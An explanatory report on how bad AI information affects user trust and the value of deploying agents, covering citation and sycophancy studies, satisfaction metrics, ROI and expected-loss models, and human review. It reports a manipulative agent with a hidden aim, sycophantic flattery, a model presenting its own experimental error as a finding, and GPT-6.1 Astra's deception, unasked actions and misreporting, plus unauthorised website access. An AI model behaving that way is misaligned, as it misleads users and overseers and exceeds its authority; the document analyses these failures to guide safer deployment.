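Citations ought to help users check an answer, but they also make it look more trustworthy to people who don't check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some of those who saw citations got random links from other people's questions.

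Users trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although they trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones. Five citations did not increase trust more than one. The effect was small, as Ding and colleagues' statistics imply that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

Participants checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address, so participants probably read the sources even less often. Those who checked reported lower trust, but it isn't clear which came first. Suspicious people may check more often, or seeing an irrelevant address may make people suspicious.

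*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports the more hopeful result that showing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though it cautions that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help. The two results are compatible because this one measures whether people use an answer appropriately, while the other measures how much they say they trust it. A relevant source can correct people who look at it, but its presence can also reassure people who don't. As described earlier, research agents usually cite working pages on the right topic, but these pages often fail to support the claim, so a quick look would seldom expose the problem.

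Users resist manipulation better when they are warned about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an agent that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some, the interface pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how each might work, and identified the hidden incentive behind it. The beliefs of people who received these warnings moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than the beliefs of those who didn't. The warned users also considered the agent less reliable and less ethical, and its advice more biased.

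In 12 interviews Smith and colleagues held while designing the interface, participants responded best to short labels on the agent's messages. One participant had sensed that the agent was pushing but "didn't know how" until a label named the tactic. Participants rarely used a more detailed side panel, and some found it overwhelming.

The main experiment doesn't show how much false alarms would reduce trust in an honest agent, because every participant talked to a manipulative one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that poorly calibrated warnings can make people sceptical of AI in general. A warning also requires someone to detect the manipulation, which is difficult when a seller has planted misleading evidence that contains no instructions.

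None of these experiments tested what happens when an assistant states its own uncertainty, so they don't settle Wei Xing's prediction that people would abandon an assistant that often said it didn't know.

### Answers that please the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the claim that bad information erodes trust. In three experiments with 2,405 people, an AI model either approved or disapproved of what a person had done in a conflict with someone else. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as a person whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the model.

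People in the live chats had a modest preference for the model that took their side. On scales that ran up to seven, they rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality and the model itself about 0.4 points higher in both capability and integrity. They also rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to want to use it again. Across the three experiments, people who received the model's approval also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

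Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did at the time.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so their results can't show how much approval raised trust and how much disapproval lowered it. A person may also reasonably distrust a model that condemns them after hearing only one side of a real dispute. The reason for the difference in trust matters less to a developer choosing between two models by their user ratings, because users rate the flattering model higher either way. As described earlier, training on such ratings can make the next model even more sycophantic.

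These experiments involved personal conflicts, which often have no agreed right answer. A buyer who wrongly believes that a small battery will run a fridge for a week would eventually find out, but until then an agent that agrees is likely to seem more helpful than one that objects. Jones and colleagues used questions that did have right answers, and they also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

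People complain about sycophancy yet prefer sycophantic answers, plausibly because they dislike flattery when they recognise it but tend to see agreement with their own views as good judgement. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that people thought worse of an agent once its tactics were pointed out to them.

People's stated trust in AI also differs from how much they rely on it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI model instead of a person, but it influenced them just as much. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people relied on advice from AI models 83% of the time and on advice from other people 65%. Low reported trust in AI is therefore weak evidence that people will ignore its advice.

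### Which failures users hold against an agent

Failures seem to erode trust mainly when users can see them. Trust is most likely to fall when an agent reports a refund that never arrives, makes a factual error in a subject the user knows well, or gives two contradictory answers that the user happens to compare. Even then, many users will not trust the agent any less.

Most of the failures described in earlier sections would not change users' trust, because users cannot detect them from the finished report. Examples include a skipped review, a qualification missing from the conclusion, and a recommendation based on a planted web page. If someone later exposes such a failure, trust may fall sharply, even among people it never affected.

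Flattery and irrelevant citations that nobody opens both increase users' trust without justification. False claims of full coverage probably do too, although none of these studies compared a report that overstated its coverage with an honest one.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of information quality

User satisfaction doesn't reflect failures that users don't see. Suppose two agents each serve 100 buyers and skip important reviews in 20 cases. The first admits this each time, which disappoints all 20 buyers. The second always claims to have covered them all, and only four of the 20 find out. If everyone else is happy, the first agent gets a satisfaction score of 80% and the second gets 96%, although both did the same work. The figures are invented, but the misleading agent will score higher whenever fewer users discover a false claim than would be disappointed by an honest admission.

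Users' approval has already misled OpenAI, which released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after a trial in which users liked it. Automated ratings can also be misleading. In Dong and colleagues' search tests, an unreliable website did not lower the answers' helpfulness scores.

Satisfaction scores are still useful for problems that users can see, such as an agent that ignores instructions or runs for an hour without making progress. To assess the quality of an agent's information, a developer would first have to check a sample of its reports against their transcripts and sources. The developer could then show users the findings and ask them to rate the reports again. The change in ratings would show how much of their satisfaction had depended on being unaware of any problems.

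## Effects on the value of deploying an agent

A buyer who is happy with an agent may still have lost time or money by using it. Liu and colleagues measure an agent's value by its Agentic ROI (return on investment). They have defined this measure in two ways, which treat the time spent on checking differently.

### Two versions of the formula

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed:

Agentic ROI = (information quality − τ) × (human time − agent time) / (interaction time × expense)

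| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Information quality | How accurate, useful and complete the agent's result is |
| τ (the Greek letter tau) | The lowest quality the user will accept |
| Human time | How long the user would take without the agent |
| Agent time | How long the agent takes |
| Interaction time | How long the user spends describing the task, clarifying it and checking the result |
| Expense | The money the agent costs, such as fees for the model |

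The formula applies only if quality exceeds τ and the agent is faster than the person. Its weakness is that it doesn't subtract checking time from the time saved. Suppose a buyer working alone could compare power stations in 60 minutes. The agent takes 10 minutes, but the buyer spends 70 instructing it and checking its work. The score is still positive, although the buyer has worked ten minutes longer than without the agent.

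A later version of the paper fixes this:

Agentic ROI = (agent quality − human quality) × (human time − interaction time) / cost

Human quality, the quality the user would achieve alone, replaces τ. Human time and interaction time mean the same as before. The agent's running time doesn't reduce the time saved, since the user can do something else while it works. Cost is the expense of running the agent. If the agent does worse than the user would alone, the score is zero.

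The table applies this formula to a task on which the buyer alone would reach a quality of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | Quality gain | Minutes saved | Cost | Agentic ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent quality of 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| The same, with an extra hour of checking | 0.2 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent quality of 0.65 | 0.05 | 100 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Agent quality below 0.6 | None | 100 | 2 | 0 |

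Bad information can therefore lower the score by reducing quality or by increasing checking time. Liu and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that checking time is inversely proportional to trust, so a user whose trust halved would check for twice as long. They also argue that an agent that makes a predictable process less predictable can require enough checking to cancel the time it saves. An airline would have this problem if its agent decided identical refund requests differently.

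The later formula also gives odd results. An agent that exactly matched the buyer's quality and saved 100 minutes would score zero, although saving time is the main reason many people delegate. If the cost in the table fell from 2 to 0.2, the score would rise from 10 to 100, but the buyer would be only 1.8 better off.

The supporting evidence is a correlation of 0.95 across five domains, which Liu and colleagues report from the survey of 34 regular users. A correlation that high would rarely arise by chance, even with five points. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to almost 1, and a single unusual domain, such as coding, could produce most of the correlation. Domain averages also hide differences between the people and tasks within each domain, and the survey had no questions about the failures themselves.

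### Losses that the formula misses

Because the quality term is an average, it can hide a rare, expensive mistake. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, describes a homeowner who asked whether to close the sale of her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for an exemption on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 if the sale fell through and she had to start again. Most graders would give that answer a high mark. At a tax rate of 15%, the omission could cost her $37,500.

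Unnoticed errors cause a different problem because they inflate the quality estimate used to calculate the score. Suppose a report looks as good as the one in the table's top row, but its true quality is 0.5. The buyer would calculate a score of 10 instead of zero. An honest agent that admitted gaps might prompt an hour of checking and score 4. A company that chose between these agents by users' estimates would pick the misleading one.

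People can also misjudge how much time an agent saves. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so some of the lost time went on reading and rejecting code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's tools. The misjudgement is more likely to persist than the slowdown, because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without the agent.

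### A model of expected loss

Counting losses separately from gains accounts for rare mistakes that cause large losses. Let *G* be the gain from a task, *p* the chance of an error and *L* the loss that an error causes. Without checks, using the agent is worth *G* − *pL* per task on average. If a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors, using the agent with checks is worth *G* − *c* − (1 − *d*)*pL*.

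If an agent produces a gain of 60 per task before errors, and 5% of its results contain an error that causes a loss of 2,000, the average loss from errors is 100 per task. Using the results unchecked therefore loses 40 per task, even though 95% of them are right. A check that costs 30 per task and catches 80% of errors reduces the average loss from errors to 20, which leaves a net gain of 10.

| Error rate | Value unchecked | Value checked | Best choice |
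|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 26 | Use the agent unchecked |
| 3% | 0 | 18 | Check |
| 5% | −40 | 10 | Check |
| 8% | −100 | −2 | Do the task without the agent |

With these figures, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of about 1.9%, and the agent stops being worth using at 7.5%. Improving accuracy from 95% to 99% would therefore both reduce the losses and make the check unnecessary.

The result depends heavily on how good the check is. If it caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, each task would lose 10. *READY or Not* (2026) found the same sensitivity when it compared 496 policies for deciding which cases an enterprise agent should pass to human reviewers. Lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, 311 of the policies could meet the reliability target only by sending every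 case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

The model leaves out the cost of correcting the errors that the check catches and the cost of false alarms. Both make checking less attractive than the table suggests.

### An attacker chooses the case

An average error rate is useful only if errors occur more or less at random. Suppose a company gives its agent 1,000 tasks, each with a gain of 60 and a 5% chance of error. An error costs 100 on 999 of the tasks and 100,000 on the remaining one, perhaps a payment to a major supplier. The company can expect to gain about 50,000 overall.

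Now suppose an outsider makes the agent get the payment wrong but changes nothing else. The expected number of errors rises from 50 to 51, so anyone watching the error rate would see almost no change. The company now expects to lose about 45,000.

An attacker can also study the check and design errors to get past it, so a check that catches 80% of ordinary errors may catch none of the attacker's. The adaptive attacks described earlier got past published defences in this way.

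An estimate of the loss from an attack should start from what the attacker could gain and what the agent has the power to do. A thief would go for the large payment, but a seller who plants reviews wants a sale and would prefer a buyer who never complains, so the seller may not want to cause the largest possible loss. In the example, having a person approve the one large payment costs 30 and removes nearly all of the risk, whereas checking every task would cost 30,000.

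### How much human review companies keep

Companies that run agents behave as if unchecked errors were expensive. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 systems that were in use or in pilot trials, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47%, fewer than five. Human judgement was the most common way of checking results, at 74%.

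In interviews, teams described how they limit the loss from an agent's mistakes. One agent investigates technical incidents and writes bug reports, but cannot change the systems it investigates. Other agents work in an isolated copy of the system until their output passes fixed checks. Just over half of the surveyed systems mainly serve the company's own employees. Interviewees said they deploy internally first because mistakes there do less harm and experts are nearby. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the order of the work in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.

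Teams therefore gave up some of an agent's capabilities for reliability, which they named as their main difficulty. This supports Liu and colleagues, since some of an agent's potential value is lost before anyone uses it. Security had less influence, as interviewees put correctness first and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep attackers out.

Survey participants could skip questions, so the figure for steps comes from 60 systems and the one for human judgement from 31. The researchers found many respondents through their professional networks, and teams that had abandoned their agents had no deployed system to describe. The data end in November 2025, several generations of models ago.

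The leading AI companies have let automated checks replace most human ones, because nobody could read all the transcripts of their agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reporting that AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of these, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of internal coding work went to further review. These reviews look for misconduct, and programmers presumably inspect some of the code in other ways.

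*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as they work, because reviewing only the finished output misses some errors and testing every possible sequence of actions beforehand is too expensive for most companies. In the expected-loss model, this supervision would raise both the cost of the check and the share of errors it catches, so it suits tasks where finding an error afterwards is no use.

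### Disappointing returns, refunds and court penalties

The evidence on failed projects is poor. In June 2025, the consultancy Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits and weak control of risk. Weiss, in *Agentic AI*, cites a PwC survey on AI of every kind, in which 56% of chief executives reported that it had neither raised revenue nor cut costs, and a Deloitte figure that only 10% of companies see a significant return from agents. Neither figure shows how much bad information contributed to these poor returns.

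Weiss's explanation is more useful than the percentages. An agent moves part of the work elsewhere, because somebody has to monitor the agent, keep records that explain its decisions and be on call when it fails. Companies expect it to save money by removing a step, as older automation did. In their business plans, they count the model's fees, which are easy to predict, but regularly underestimate the running costs of this work.

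Court and contract records give firmer figures for the cost of single failures. In the Air Canada case mentioned earlier, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline in February 2024 to pay the customer about C$812, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 after readers found invented references and a made-up court quotation in a government report it had partly written with a language model.

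Lawyers have also had to pay for false citations. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for a brief in which ChatGPT had fabricated 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases. In Lacey v. State Farm, decided in May 2025, two law firms had to pay about $31,000 for a brief with false citations. Looking up 23 quotations at five minutes each takes less than two hours, which is little work compared with the loss it can prevent. The lawyers in both cases skipped such checks, which suggests that people don't always calculate expected losses before they rely on AI.

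These cases involved chatbots and research tools more than agents that act alone, and they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs and reports contain unnoticed errors. The airline, the consultancy and the lawyers bore a loss that their clients or customers might otherwise have borne. But if the buyer's agent recommends a poor power station, the buyer will probably bear the loss, so the company that runs the agent has less reason to prevent it.

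### Work that is two-thirds right

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or returned every output if a person had submitted it.

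In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra also gave a misleading report. It ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been misled, and would have had to check the experiment's settings to discover the mistake.

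In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, so a general benchmark score is a poor basis for estimating *p* in a particular job.

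An agent that scores 65% may save much less than 65% of the work, because an employee who doesn't know which parts are wrong has to check everything, and for some tasks that takes nearly as long as starting afresh. The value of an agent can therefore stay low while its scores rise, and then jump once its work no longer needs a full check. This happened with a simple chart-making exercise, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

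Epoch is a single organisation with demanding standards, and it graded the work by hand. A company with looser requirements might accept much of what Epoch sent back.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* that the model could also fail to accurately report what it had done.

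Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that observers expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That ability would normally make an agent more valuable, since the user spends less time on it. But the user also sees less of the work and depends more on the agent's account of it, so an unreliable account does the most harm when the agent needs the least supervision.

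For OpenAI, these failures removed the value of releasing a more capable agent. This case supports Liu and colleagues' claim more directly than any other, but the model's unauthorised actions may have influenced the decision more than its false reports did. OpenAI has not said what it would have decided if the false reports had been the only problem. The company was also under outside pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, calls the decision a delay and notes that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

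The commercial loss may have been small, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. OpenAI also made the decision based on its own tests, before any customer could lose trust or money. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that a private company should not make such choices. The expected-loss model gives a reason to agree with this objection, because a developer may give less weight to the losses of users and strangers than to its own.

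### Why use keeps growing

People are using agents more, which one would not expect if these failures did as much damage as Liu and colleagues suggest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. Among the builders Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed who had compared an agent with an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. Interviewees reported that even agents that took minutes finished about ten times faster than people.

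Use alone is weak evidence of an agent's value, because many users can't see its failures. Spending by companies that measure their results is better evidence. Such spending can be rational under the expected-loss model, because many tasks have a small *L*. If a list of gift ideas is worth 5 to someone, and one list in five contains a bad idea that wastes 2, the list is still worth 4.6 on average. Checking it is worthwhile only if the effort is worth less than 0.4.

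Other tasks have a small *c*. A programmer can run a set of tests in seconds, and Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues identify coding as one of the rare areas with such quick automatic checks. They contrast it with insurance, where a company may learn of an agent's mistake only when it loses money or a patient's approval comes late. Quick checks probably help explain why agents spread first among programmers despite the many unfaithful reports in everyday coding work, since a programmer can ignore the report and run the program.

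Cheaper models make it affordable to run an agent several times, or to have a second model look for errors, but they don't lower the cost of people's time. As the agent's fees approach zero, almost all of the cost of using it comes from checking its work and from its mistakes, so reliability matters more to its value than it did when models were expensive.

The growth in use is therefore evidence against the claim that bad information makes agents not worth deploying. But companies may still use agents for fewer tasks, and supervise them more, than they would if they could trust the agents' reports.

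### When spending on robustness and security pays

A protective measure is worth using if it is expected to prevent more loss than it causes, counting its expense and any good answers it withholds. Whether it does depends largely on three properties of the deployment.

The more autonomy an agent has, the more of its errors take effect. When an agent only recommends a portable power station, the buyer may notice that it weighs 40 kilograms, but nobody checks the choice if the agent also places the order. Early mistakes matter even more in long runs, because every later step builds on them.

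An error costs less when it can be reversed. Suppose a bad choice of power station would waste 600, but the shop accepts returns and charges 30 for postage. With a 5% error rate, the expected loss falls from 30 to 1.5 per purchase, so an elaborate check is no longer worthwhile. However, a return can't undo the harm to someone whose medical equipment has already lost power overnight.

An average error rate from spot checks is a useful measure for an agent that reads only a company's own records, because its mistakes will mostly be ordinary ones. If an agent reads web pages or email, outsiders can influence what it does, so it needs limits on the worst thing it can do even if spot checks find hardly any errors.

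| Agent's task | Does it act alone? | Can someone undo an error? | Can outsiders influence it? | Spending that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest gift ideas | No | Yes | Yes, but with little to gain | Almost none |
| Draft bug reports from internal records | No | Yes | Rarely | Spot checks against the records |
| Recommend a power station from web reviews | No | Usually, by returning it | Yes | Tracing where the decisive claims came from |
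| Decide airline refunds | Yes | Partly | Yes, through customers' messages | Fixed rules, and repeated tests for consistency |
| Pay invoices that arrive by email | Yes | Often not | Yes | Payment limits, and human approval of new payees |

Whether a defence is worth building also depends on how many tasks the agent handles. A defence that costs 50,000 to build and saves 5 per task pays for itself after 10,000 tasks, which a large shop's agent might handle in a day and a small firm's might never reach. Developers of widely used models can spread the cost over far more tasks than any of their customers can, so they should usually pay for defences that work everywhere. The company deploying the agent still has to set the payment limit, because only it knows which of its tasks could cost 100,000.
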